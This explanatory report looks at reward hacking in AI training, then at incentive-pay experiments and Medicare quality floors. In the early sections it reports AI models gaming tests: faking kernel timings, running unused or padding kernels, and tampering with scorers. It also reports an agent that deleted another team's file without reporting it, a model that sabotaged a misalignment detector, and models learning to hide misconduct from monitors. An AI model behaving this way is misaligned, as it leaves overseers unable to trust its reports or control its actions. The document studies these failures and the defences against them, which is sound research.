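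Lin and colleagues closed these gaps one at a time. For example, their program checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions, and it moves the inputs to new memory addresses before each run so that stored results are harder to reuse. They also have people review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because new exploits still appear occasionally.

Their scoring rule provides a more general check. For each task, they estimate the shortest time T₀ that the hardware could take, based on the amount of arithmetic and data involved. With T for the kernel's time and B for the baseline's, the score is

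S = 1 / (1 + (T − T₀)/(B − T₀))

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that takes 60 microseconds scores 0.83. A measured time below 50 should be impossible, so it triggers an inspection. This check catches the most extreme false times, but it misses a kernel that hides just enough work to measure 60 microseconds.

A speedup can be misleading even when the timer works. KernelBench ran its PyTorch programs with a standard hardware acceleration switched off. A kernel that used this acceleration looked much faster than PyTorch, although any PyTorch user can switch on the same acceleration with one setting. With a fairer baseline and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's mean speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch. Most of the fall came from the baseline. A floor that requires a kernel to beat the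 reference is therefore easy to meet if the reference is slow.

### Tasks completed in name only

Some programs produce the right output in an accurately measured time but do not contain the kernel the developer asked for. A simple rule against this failed in AutoTriton, an earlier model that writes kernels in the Triton language. Its reward was zero if the code lacked the marker that identifies a Triton kernel, but the model learned to include a marked kernel that the program never used. Liu and colleagues found hacks in about 10 percent of AutoTriton's answers to single-operation tasks.

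Dr. Kernel replaced the text-based rule with a check on what happens when the program runs. The system records every Triton kernel that the processor executes and marks the answer incorrect if none ran. It tests the program in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because one program had skipped the real calculation in training mode.

During training of the 14-billion-parameter model, the hacking rate on tasks with several operations fell from about 20 percent to 3 percent. On single-operation tasks, the trained model's rate was 1.7 percent. A version trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps. This is the best evidence from any of these projects that a repair reduced hacking. However, the hacking rate appears to come from the same check used in training, so a program that fooled the check would not be counted as hacking.

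Tehrani and colleagues list six hacks from their work on GPT-5, all of which can produce correct output. They used two defences. The first traces every name the main program refers to, without running the code, and requires at least one to be a kernel. The second is a GPT-5 judge that looks for the six hacks and can also report an unknown type. The table compares the first defence with Dr. Kernel's record of what actually runs, based on how each method works.

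| Hack | Would tracing the code catch it? | Would recording what runs catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls PyTorch and contains no kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Defines a kernel but never uses it | Yes | Yes |
| Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No | Yes |
| Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a kernel | No | No |
| Uses kernels to add zero or multiply by one | No | No |
| Runs a kernel and ignores its output | No | No |

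In the last three cases a kernel does run, so catching them requires judging whether its work is useful. In the GPT-5 study, the language-model judge does this.

After training, GPT-5 solved 77.0 percent of tasks on the first attempt, up from 43.7 percent. The share of its kernels that beat PyTorch's compiler rose from 14.8 to 21.8 percent. Tehrani and colleagues identify six hacks that a strong model finds, but they do not report how often any of them occurred with or without the defences, so we cannot tell from their study whether the defences reduced them.

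### Correct code with no real speedup

Once Dr. Kernel had to run a real kernel, it often wrote an easy one. In one case, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation that took only 0.014 percent of the processor's running time, and left the rest to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. During training, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch rose steadily, while the share with a speedup of at least 1.2× levelled off after about 100 steps.

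The reward explains much of this. A lazy program that matches the reference speed earns 2.0, and one that runs 1.2× faster earns 2.2. An attempt at the faster program earns nothing if the program is wrong, so it has to succeed more than 91 percent of the time to earn more on average. The lazy programs met the floor honestly, but the extra reward for speed was too small to justify the risk.

Liu and colleagues added a third term for correct kernels, the share of the processor's running time spent in kernels that the model wrote:

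R = correct × (1 + speedup + share)

The lazy program still receives a reward of about 2.0. A program with a speedup of 1.2× and a share of 86 percent receives 3.06, so an attempt at it needs to succeed only 65 percent of the time to match that on average. A filter also removed most lazy programs from the training data. It discards any program with a share below 30 percent, keeps any with a share of at least 40 percent, and keeps some of those in between.

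These changes raised the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2×. On tasks with several operations, the 8-billion-parameter model's share rose from 5.6 percent before reinforcement learning to 20.0 percent at the end. But 46.0 percent of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, so more than half of those still had a speedup below 1.2×.

The new term, the share of runtime spent in the program's own kernels, can also be faked. Suppose a program leaves the whole task to PyTorch and then runs a useless kernel that makes it take two thirds longer. Its speedup is 0.6 and its share is 0.4, so its reward is 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, the same as without the useless kernel. Any amount of useless work gives this total, because the share rises by as much as the speedup falls. But the filter keeps the padded program and discards the unpadded one. Liu and colleagues argue that the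 speedup term dominates because the share cannot exceed 1, but that does not rule out this case. They do not report a policy that did this.

### Strict rules that reject valid work

Each new rule also risks rejecting legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues banned extra streams to stop agents from hiding work in them, although streams are also a standard way to run operations in parallel. They accept that some legitimate kernels may therefore not match the compiled baseline, but argue that the large kernels used in language models typically gain little from streams.

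Dr. Kernel's filter can discard very good kernels, because a faster kernel takes up less of the running time. Suppose one operation takes half of a program's time and the model makes it ten times faster. The program speeds up by 1.8×, but the new kernel takes only 9 percent of the new running time, so the filter discards the example. A better filter might measure how much of the original running time the new kernels replace.

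An unusually large speedup can also be legitimate. In one KernelBench task, the reference code multiplies a diagonal matrix, in which nearly every entry is zero, by another matrix. CUDA-L1 replaced the full multiplication with far fewer element-by-element products and ran 64× faster. The same shortcut written in plain PyTorch would get no reward under Dr. Kernel's check, because no Triton kernel would run. It might also appear to exceed the hardware limit in SOL-ExecBench, because Lin and colleagues calculate that limit from the dimensions of the data, not its values.

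Whether a shortcut is valid sometimes depends on what the developer wants. Lowering precision can be a hack, but Zhang and colleagues switched on an acceleration for PyTorch that also lowers precision slightly. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the output stays within a tight tolerance. Zhang and colleagues vary the values of the test inputs but not their dimensions, because writing a kernel for one particular size is a normal way to make it faster.

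If a hard gate wrongly rejects a valid kernel, the kernel gets no reward, so the policy learns to avoid whatever valid technique triggered the rule.

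## What frontier models and their developers' reports show

Each of the kernel studies followed a few models through one kind of task. Several organisations now run the same tests on finished models from different developers and count how often each one cheats. The models aren't trained during these tests, so cheating isn't reinforced. The rates reflect habits the models probably learned in earlier training, along with any shortcuts they work out during the test.

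### How often current models cheat

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking that includes a reward-hacking benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools). The benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

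| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The benchmark is small. If every scenario had five runs, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8 percent would be a single case of cheating. The true number of runs must be different, because no whole number of cases out of 125 gives 4.1 percent, but the lowest rates probably still come from very few cases. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

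Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check what counted as cheating. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan works on benchmarks with Nvidia, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and Nvidia's models appear in the tracker.

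Cheating rates were much higher on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Opus 5.5 again did best, but it cheated 11 percent of the time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39 percent, Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75 percent, and Grok reached 78 percent. Any OpenAI models tested must therefore have cheated at least 39 percent of the time, although OpenAI took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking a few weeks later. OpenAI's newer models may have improved, or the two benchmarks may elicit cheating in different ways.

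The definition of cheating also varies. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Under that definition, a program that exploits a weak test without breaking a stated rule might not count. A language model reads the full record of each attempt and flags violations. UK AISI treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss violations.

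The results are more consistent about which developers' models cheat most. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model exploited some of its coding and non-coding tasks, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. Grok models were at or near the bottom in all three comparisons, and Claude models did well in all three. This suggests lasting differences in how the companies train their models, though Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so models from one company can differ just as much.

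### A capability estimate that depends on cheating

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR obtained three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

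| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, works like a hard gate because an attempt earns credit only if it succeeds and the evaluators detect no cheating. A successful attempt therefore still earns credit if they miss the cheating. The rule can also understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit.

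R&D World notes that METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several long tasks because Sol had cheated on every attempt at them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a summary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are closed. Baronio and colleagues' smaller kernel models similarly copied PyTorch when they could not write a working kernel.

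GPT-6.2 Sol's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark five months later was much lower, at 1.1 percent, but this may be partly because the tasks were easier. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks, whereas METR's hardest ones would take a person many hours. A capable model is probably less likely to cheat on a task that it can easily finish.

### What developers disclose about their rewards

Connecting these rates with reward design requires knowing how each developer combined its reward terms, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not publish the terms, weights or gates behind the models in Gray Swan's table. Tehrani and colleagues used a gated reward with GPT-5, but only to fine-tune it on kernels after its original training.

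Developers of open-weight models, who release the trained parameters, have disclosed more, including the summed reward used to train R1-Zero and the minimum used to train KuaiRP. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek-AI added learned reward models for general questions. To limit reward hacking, it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Even a published reward formula leaves out much of what determines hacking, such as whether the model can edit the tests that score it. An outsider would also need the training environment, meaning the tasks and the code that scores them.

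### Training a model to cheat

Anthropic has run two experiments on what a model learns from environments it can exploit. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the first, which the company published in November 2025. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to hide its aims and cooperate with imagined bad actors, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend).

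The researchers then trained the model on human feedback. Afterwards, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. This second measurement, of quality in conversation, did not correct behaviour in a setting it did not cover. This resembles the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, except that here the feedback omitted a whole kind of task.

A more successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, changed the prompt rather than the reward. The researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. This greatly reduced the wider misalignment, while strict warnings against hacking increased it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with deception and sabotage. The technique could therefore reduce this misalignment even if the model hacks just as often.

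Qi and colleagues at Anthropic ran the second experiment, published in August 2026. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them badly specified or impossible to solve honestly. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on benchmarks. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. But it would do both if the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

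Faisal summarises Anthropic's August research differently, as evidence that cheating in training leads to more serious misalignment later. The two accounts are compatible if the serious misbehaviour appears mainly when the model expects a grade. That would still be dangerous, since an agent may treat many real tasks as graded. This effect is also narrower than the one in the 2025 experiment, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may have seen its hacking as serving the legitimate purpose of passing its training, which would fit the results of inoculation prompting.

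Impossible tasks are a particular problem for gates. Suppose an agent attempts one eight times, honestly reporting failure in seven attempts and tampering with the tests in the eighth. A reward for passing the tests favours the eighth attempt, and so does any reward that counts honesty only after the tests pass. A floor on honesty removes that attempt's reward, but all eight attempts then score zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

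A weighted sum can do better here:

R = tests passed + 2 × honest report

An honest success earns 3 points, an honest failure 2, and a cheat 1. This ranking requires a reliable check on honesty, because without one a model could cheat and still earn 3 points. A developer who can identify impossible tasks could remove them instead.

### Why the rates cannot be credited to reward design

Anthropic took up that option after an assessment of security incidents involving its models. It says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour and is continuing to expand its alignment training. It has also added pre-release tests, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, because its earlier audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

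The cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. Repaired environments, more alignment training or an undisclosed change to the reward could each have caused this fall. It is unclear which of Anthropic's changes came early enough to affect Opus 5.5. Differences in cheating rates between companies are hard to explain for the same reason, and their models also differ in size, data and ability.

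A developer can also use a monitor's verdict as a reward term. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising the misconduct a monitor detects can teach a model to hide it rather than stop. A drop in detected misconduct could therefore mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

A model may also behave well in a test because it expects the test to penalise cheating. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation or a monitor in everyday use. Hacker Opus behaved worse when it could see a grader, but a reward-seeking model that expected the grader to punish cheating would behave better. CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika told IT Brew that telling a model in the prompt to do its own work is sometimes an effective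 remedy.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* comes closest to isolating a cause. It reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate of exploitation, but this finding is about that kind of training as a whole. It does not compare summed rewards with gated ones, or one reward term with several. To separate those effects in frontier models, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same checks and monitoring, and change only the rule that combines the scores. The developer would then need to count cheating with a measure that was not used in any of the rewards.

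## Experiments on paying people for quantity and quality

Economists have run experiments on paid workers that change the pay rule, keep the job the same, and count errors with a measure that does not affect pay. Nobody has published a comparable test for frontier models. Many of the experiments on workers test Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that paying for quantity draws effort away from quality.

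### A bonus for quantity and a secret quality check

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers packed or finished clocks, alarms and GPS accessories, or did simple assembly on clock parts. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5 percent of the items and did not note who had made them. For the experiment, the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded its maker.

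Each of the nine sessions lasted about three days. After a baseline period, the researchers randomly chose half the workers to receive a bonus, while the other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The bonus paid a fixed amount for each item above an hourly target and nothing for quality. The target was on average 24 percent higher than normal output. In one session, the bonus added about 40 percent to a day's pay.

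The table shows the effects on output, compared with the letter alone, and on the defect rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number possible. The estimates come from 2,272 hourly observations.

| Workers' usual pay | Rise in output with the bonus | Rise in defect rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 16.2% | 72.4% |
| Flat hourly wage | 29.0% | 97.0% |
| Piece rate | 3.7% | Not significant |

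The order of the conditions was random and every worker experienced both, so the bonus very probably caused the overall changes. The size of the rise in defects is less certain. Hong and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the defect rate, which is undefined for the quarter of hours with no defects, so they added 0.0000001 to every rate. On that scale, a rise from no defects to 1 percent is a change of 11.5, but a rise from 1 percent to 100 percent is a change of only 4.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often workers had an hour with no defects. They report reaching the same conclusion with other added values and with the plain defect rate.

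The plain averages are easier to interpret, although they do not adjust for differences between sessions. Workers made 1.2 percent of the possible mistakes with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus (p = 0.06). If each item allows one mistake, a group that made 1,000 items with 12 defects with the letter would make 1,162 items with 18.6 defects with the bonus. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, the employer would lose money only if each extra defect cost more than about 25 times the value of an item. Hong and colleagues also found that output net of defects rose.

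Even with the bonus, the workers avoided more than 98 percent of possible mistakes, although they had no reason to think anyone was tracing mistakes to them. That makes them more like the teacher in the multitask example than the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### Why usual pay may matter

The workers on piece rates barely increased their output, so there was little extra speed that could have lowered quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their limit. If so, the result does not show that piece rates are harmless, because the workers may have traded quality for speed when their employer first introduced the piece rate, long before the experiment.

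The difference between the two groups is also weaker evidence than the overall effect. Each factory had its own type of base pay, so workers on flat wages and workers on piece rates also had different employers and often did different tasks. Hong and colleagues chose supporting tasks that needed little training, partly to limit such differences, but random assignment did not remove them.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues became more cautious about this comparison over time. In an earlier draft under the same title, they claimed "sharp evidence" of a trade-off and wrote that the bonus raised output slightly "without affecting quality" for workers on piece rates (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013). In the abstract of the published version, they report only that the effect is statistically significant for workers on flat wages and not for the others (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018). The later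 wording is better, since an effect too small or too noisy to detect may still exist. The rise in output was also larger in the 2013 draft (25.6 percent) because they compared the bonus with the baseline period, so the figure included the effect of receiving a letter.

Quality may hold up better when managers can see it, even if they do not pay for it. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a quantity bonus had no detectable effect on quality in tasks where managers could observe it. They also cite an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which a journal paid referees for submitting reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse. Their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

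Three days is too short to tell how a permanent bonus would work. The letters described the bonus as a short-term scheme, so workers may have made an effort they could not have sustained for months. They also had little time to find shortcuts, and their managers had little time to notice the defects and respond.

### Fines for errors

In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) tested a pay rule that included quality. They recruited students in Shenzhen, China, as interns to type survey questionnaires into a computer, and 59 completed the four-week internship. Another firm had already typed and checked the same questionnaires, so a program could count every error.

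A random draw placed each student in a morning or an afternoon shift. Supervisors checked half of the morning workers each day and a tenth of the afternoon workers. For the first seven working days after training, everyone earned 50 yuan a day, and supervisors reprimanded workers for any mistakes they found. Everyone then moved to a piece rate of 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, with a fine for errors if a supervisor checked the work:

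pay if checked = 1.2 × N × (1 − 1.5E)

Here N is the number of questionnaires and E is the share of entries with errors. A worker who completed 50 questionnaires with an error rate of 4 percent earned 60 yuan if nobody checked the work and 56.4 yuan if somebody did. With m for the chance of a check, average pay is

1.2 × (N − 1.5m × N × E)

This is a weighted sum of quantity and errors. The checking rate sets the weight on errors, which was 0.75 in the morning and 0.15 in the afternoon.

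| Group | Errors, daily wage | Errors, piece rate | Words per day, daily wage | Words per day, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent checked | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50 percent checked | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

With few checks, the piece rate increased both output and errors. With frequent checks, output rose less and the error rate fell. The two changes in the error rate differ by 0.32 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Heywood and colleagues conclude that a piece rate can improve quality if the expected fine is large enough, but their averages do not show a significant fall in the error rate within the closely checked group alone. The evidence that frequent checks prevented a loss of quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produced a gain.

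Frequent checks also reduced the gain in output. Multiplying the averages in the table shows that, under the piece rate, the loosely checked group gained about 1,600 correct words a day and made 84 more errors, while the closely checked group gained about 900 correct words and made 11 more errors. The employer therefore gave up roughly ten correct words for each error avoided, which would be worthwhile for medical records but not for rough survey data. The slower growth in output was not significant in every analysis, so the actual loss could be smaller.

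The fines were small. If a closely checked worker completed 50 questionnaires a day, cutting the error rate from 4 to 3 percent would have raised average pay by only 0.45 yuan. Workers may have responded as much to the unpleasantness of a fine as to its size, or they may have overestimated the chance of a check, since nobody told them that the two groups were checked at different rates.

While pay was fixed, both groups had the same error rate, so frequent checks did not seem to improve accuracy. The closely checked group also typed 20 percent fewer words. Heywood and colleagues infer that checks without financial consequences discourage workers, but time of day may also explain the gap, because the closely checked group always worked in the morning and the other group always in the afternoon. Any constant effect of the time of day cancels out when comparing how much each group changed, but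 not when comparing the two groups under fixed pay. Everyone also switched to the piece rate at the same time, so practice may explain part of the rise in output in both groups.

Students' attitudes to the job seemed to matter about as much as the checks. For each extra point students gave the job on a scale of how meaningful they found it, their error rate was 0.18 percentage points lower and they produced about 700 more words a day. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not assign attitudes at random.

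Other field experiments suggest that monitoring protects quality. According to Heywood and colleagues, Guiteras and Jack found that monitoring piece-rate workers in Malawi improved the quality of their work but somewhat reduced the quantity. Nagin and colleagues found that staff at a fundraising call centre cheated less when they were monitored more intensively.

### Paying only for acceptable work

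Under a quality floor, a questionnaire with too many errors would earn nothing. The closest example that Heywood and colleagues describe is an experiment by Shi (2010), who randomly assigned workers thinning trees to an hourly wage or a piece rate. Piece-rate workers had to redo any sampled tree that fell below a quality standard. They produced more than the hourly workers, and quality did not fall.

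The windscreen fitters studied by Lazear (2000) faced a similar rule. According to Hong and colleagues, the fitters earned a piece rate but had to replace any defective windscreen at their own cost. Neither example isolates the effect of the quality floor, because neither compares it with the same piece rate without the obligation to redo bad work.

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned workers to all three pay rules: quantity alone, quantity with a quality term, and quantity subject to a quality floor. The closest available comparison requires combining separate studies.

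| Pay rule | Study | Change in output | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity only | Hong and colleagues | Up 16%, compared with a letter | Defect rate rose |
| Quantity with fines, 10% of workers checked | Heywood and colleagues | Up 12%, compared with a daily wage | Error rate rose by 0.15 points |
| Quantity with fines, 50% of workers checked | Heywood and colleagues | Up 8%, compared with a daily wage | Error rate fell by 0.17 points |
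| Substandard work redone | Shi, as Heywood and colleagues describe it | Higher than with an hourly wage | No fall |

The pattern is what the theory predicts, but the rows differ in the work, the size of the incentive and the workers. The table cannot show whether a floor protects quality better than a fine, or whether workers under a floor settle just above the minimum, as the agent in the effort example does.

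Data entry would suit a direct comparison, because an employer could pay one group per questionnaire, fine a second group for errors, and pay a third only for questionnaires below a set error rate. A program could count all the errors in each group, including those that did not affect pay. However, the test would provide little evidence about faking, because a typist can hardly fake accuracy when the program already has the correct entries. It would mainly measure whether people trade accuracy for speed.

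### Better measures of individual sales

Most jobs have more than two measures of performance. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, analysed an experiment at a German retail bank that sold loans, investments, savings plans and credit cards. Each branch earned a bonus pool if its total profit exceeded a target, and the branch manager divided the pool among the staff. Managers could see the branch's profits but had to rely on impressions to judge each employee's contribution.

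In July 2003, the bank gave managers in 23 of its more than 250 branches data on the profit each employee earned on every product, and told them to base bonuses on those data. Bank staff had chosen these branches at random from groups of similar branches. The table shows the approximate change in their profits over the next six months compared with the other branches, and "n.s." marks estimates not significant at the 5 percent level.

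| Product | All branches | Up to 6 employees | More than 6 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | +0.7% (n.s.) | −2.8% | +1.6% (n.s.) |
| Investments | +18% | +28% | +15% |
| Savings plans | +42% | +2% (n.s.) | +52% |
| Credit cards | +10% (n.s.) | +3% (n.s.) | +11% (n.s.) |
| Total | +2.0% | −0.5% (n.s.) | +2.6% |

Loans made up more than 90 percent of profits, so even large increases in the other products had little effect on the total. Manthei and Sliwka argue that managers with little time had concentrated on loans, and that the new figures raised the reward for products they had neglected. Staff in larger branches could specialise, but in small ones the same people sold everything, so time spent on investments left less for loans. Better measurement of the minor products therefore drew effort away from loans only where the same employees had to sell both.

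Manthei and Sliwka also infer that staff delayed some sales until the bank would credit them individually under the new system. The bank announced the system two months in advance, and appointments that staff arranged with customers immediately rose by about 11 percent, but profits did not rise significantly until July. June appointments also predicted July profits more strongly in these branches than in the others. The evidence is suggestive, since three of the four positive results were significant only at the 10 percent level.

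The experiment did not test a separate quality term. Both the reward and the results were based on profit, and nobody measured whether the extra investments suited the customers who bought them. If staff had pushed unsuitable products, profit over those six months might have been just as high.

### A scorecard with 17 measures

Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, studied a more direct attempt to combine several measures. A distributor of heating and plumbing products had paid bonuses based on branch profit, but its senior managers worried that staff were neglecting customers and suppliers. In August 2002, one division replaced the profit bonus with a balanced scorecard of 17 measures, including profit growth, customer satisfaction, stock availability and staff retention. Each measure received a green, amber or red grade, and each month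 a branch worker earned

points = 3 × greens + 1.5 × ambers

A point was worth £1 in 2003, so a worker could earn at most £51 a month from the scorecard, about 5 percent of the average worker's salary. The grades used thresholds, but each measure earned its points independently, so the scorecard had no quality floor. A red grade for customer satisfaction all year would cost each worker in the branch at most £36. Each measure also had a cap, because improvement beyond green earned nothing.

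Griffith and Neely compared 156 branches in this division with the nearest branches of another division that kept the profit bonus. Relative to the comparison branches, monthly sales per branch rose by about £8,300 in the first year, or roughly 5 percent of average sales, and by about £8,900 in the second. Costs also rose, especially for transport and labour. The estimated gains in trading profit, £771 and £995 a month, were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

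At branches run by managers with more than ten years' experience, trading profits rose by about £1,900 a month in the first year and £2,200 in the second, while branches with less experienced managers gained almost nothing. Griffith and Neely conclude from interviews that experienced managers knew how to act on the scores. For instance, one relied on long-serving counter staff to notice when a regular customer had stopped coming in. The published version, *Performance Pay and Managerial Experience in Multitask Teams* (2009), also emphasises experience.

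The scorecard ran for two years, much longer than the other experiments, but the company did not choose the branches at random. The managing director of the division that adopted it was keen on the idea, and that division's trading profits had been falling relative to the other division's before the change. The scorecard also gave managers new information and ended their discretion over bonuses. It is therefore unclear how much of the change in results came from combining 17 measures in one reward.

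The interviews do offer some evidence that managers favoured easy points. One manager said of the red, amber and green grades, "I knew which ones I could influence easily", and that he worked on those and left the rest. A green grade on an easy measure earned the same three points as one on a measure that mattered more to the company.

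## Thresholds and composite scores in public and corporate pay schemes

The distributor's scorecard paid for each measure separately, so staff kept their points for profit even when customer satisfaction was graded red. The Shared Savings Program in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, is stricter. Doctors and hospitals in the program form accountable care organizations (ACOs), which take joint responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. An ACO that spends less than expected can keep part of the savings, but only if its care meets a quality standard. According to Health Policy Alternatives' *Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule for 2026* (2025), 477 ACOs served more than 11.2 million people in January 2025.

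### A quality floor for shared savings

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets a spending benchmark for each ACO. In *Shared Savings and Losses, Assignment and Quality Performance Standard Methodology* (2026), CMS lists two main conditions for a payment. Spending must be far enough below the benchmark, and the ACO must meet the quality standard or a lower alternative. An ACO that meets the full standard receives

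payment = savings × maximum sharing rate

The quality score is itself a composite. For 2026 it covers eight measures: a patient survey, hospital readmissions, admissions of patients with several chronic conditions, control of blood sugar and blood pressure, and screening for depression, breast cancer and colorectal cancer. CMS compares each ACO's score with those in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), its general quality scheme for clinicians.

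The rule, *Determining the ACO quality performance standard* (42 CFR 425.512), set the floor at the 30th percentile of MIPS scores (the score that 30 percent of participants fall below) for 2021 to 2023 and raised it to the 40th percentile from 2024. The table shows the resulting thresholds, taken from CMS and, for 2025, from the trade association NAACOS (2025).

| Year | Basis | Score required |
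|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30th percentile in 2023 | 65.76 |
| 2024 | Average 40th percentile, 2020 to 2022 | 77.05 |
| 2025 | Average 40th percentile, 2021 to 2023 | 76.70 |
| 2026 | Average 40th percentile, 2022 to 2024 | 73.85 |

CMS's *Medicare Shared Savings Program Quality Performance Standard* (2025) lists 77.73, 74.54 and 69.27 as the three values used to set the 2026 threshold. The threshold fell because other clinicians' scores fell. An ACO with a steady score of 75 would have missed the threshold in 2025 but would meet it in 2026.

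Using past years also lets an ACO know the threshold before the year starts. NAACOS requested this change, according to its *MSSP Quality Scoring for 2024*. Knowing the threshold helps an ACO plan, but it also makes it easier to aim for a score just above it.

Because the floor applies to the combined score, good screening rates can make up for a high readmission rate. Another route to the maximum sharing rate is even less strict. An ACO that fully reports five clinical measures in certain formats only has to reach the 10th percentile on one of four outcome measures and the 40th percentile on one of the other seven measures. It could come last on the remaining six and still qualify. CMS offers this route to encourage reporting in those formats. New ACOs can qualify in their first year just by reporting.

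### From a cliff to a sliding scale

The program began with a more gradual rule. Under the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, an ACO lost its savings if it missed the minimum on every measure in a group of related measures. Otherwise, its average score across the groups determined its share of the savings.

In 2021 and 2022, an ACO that missed the quality standard received no share of savings. The law firm Epstein Becker Green calls this a "quality cliff" in *2023 physician fee schedule final rule supports health equity*. Since 2023, an ACO below the standard can still receive a reduced payment if it reaches the 10th percentile on at least one outcome measure. CMS sets the reduced rate by multiplying the maximum sharing rate by the ACO's quality score. In an example from NAACOS, a maximum rate of 40 percent and a score of 45 give a final rate of 18 percent.

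The table applies both rules to an ACO with $10 million in savings and a maximum rate of 40 percent, using the 2026 threshold.

| Quality score | Payment, all or nothing | Payment, sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | $0 | $1.8 million |
| 73 | $0 | $2.92 million |
| 74 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 90 | $4 million | $4 million |

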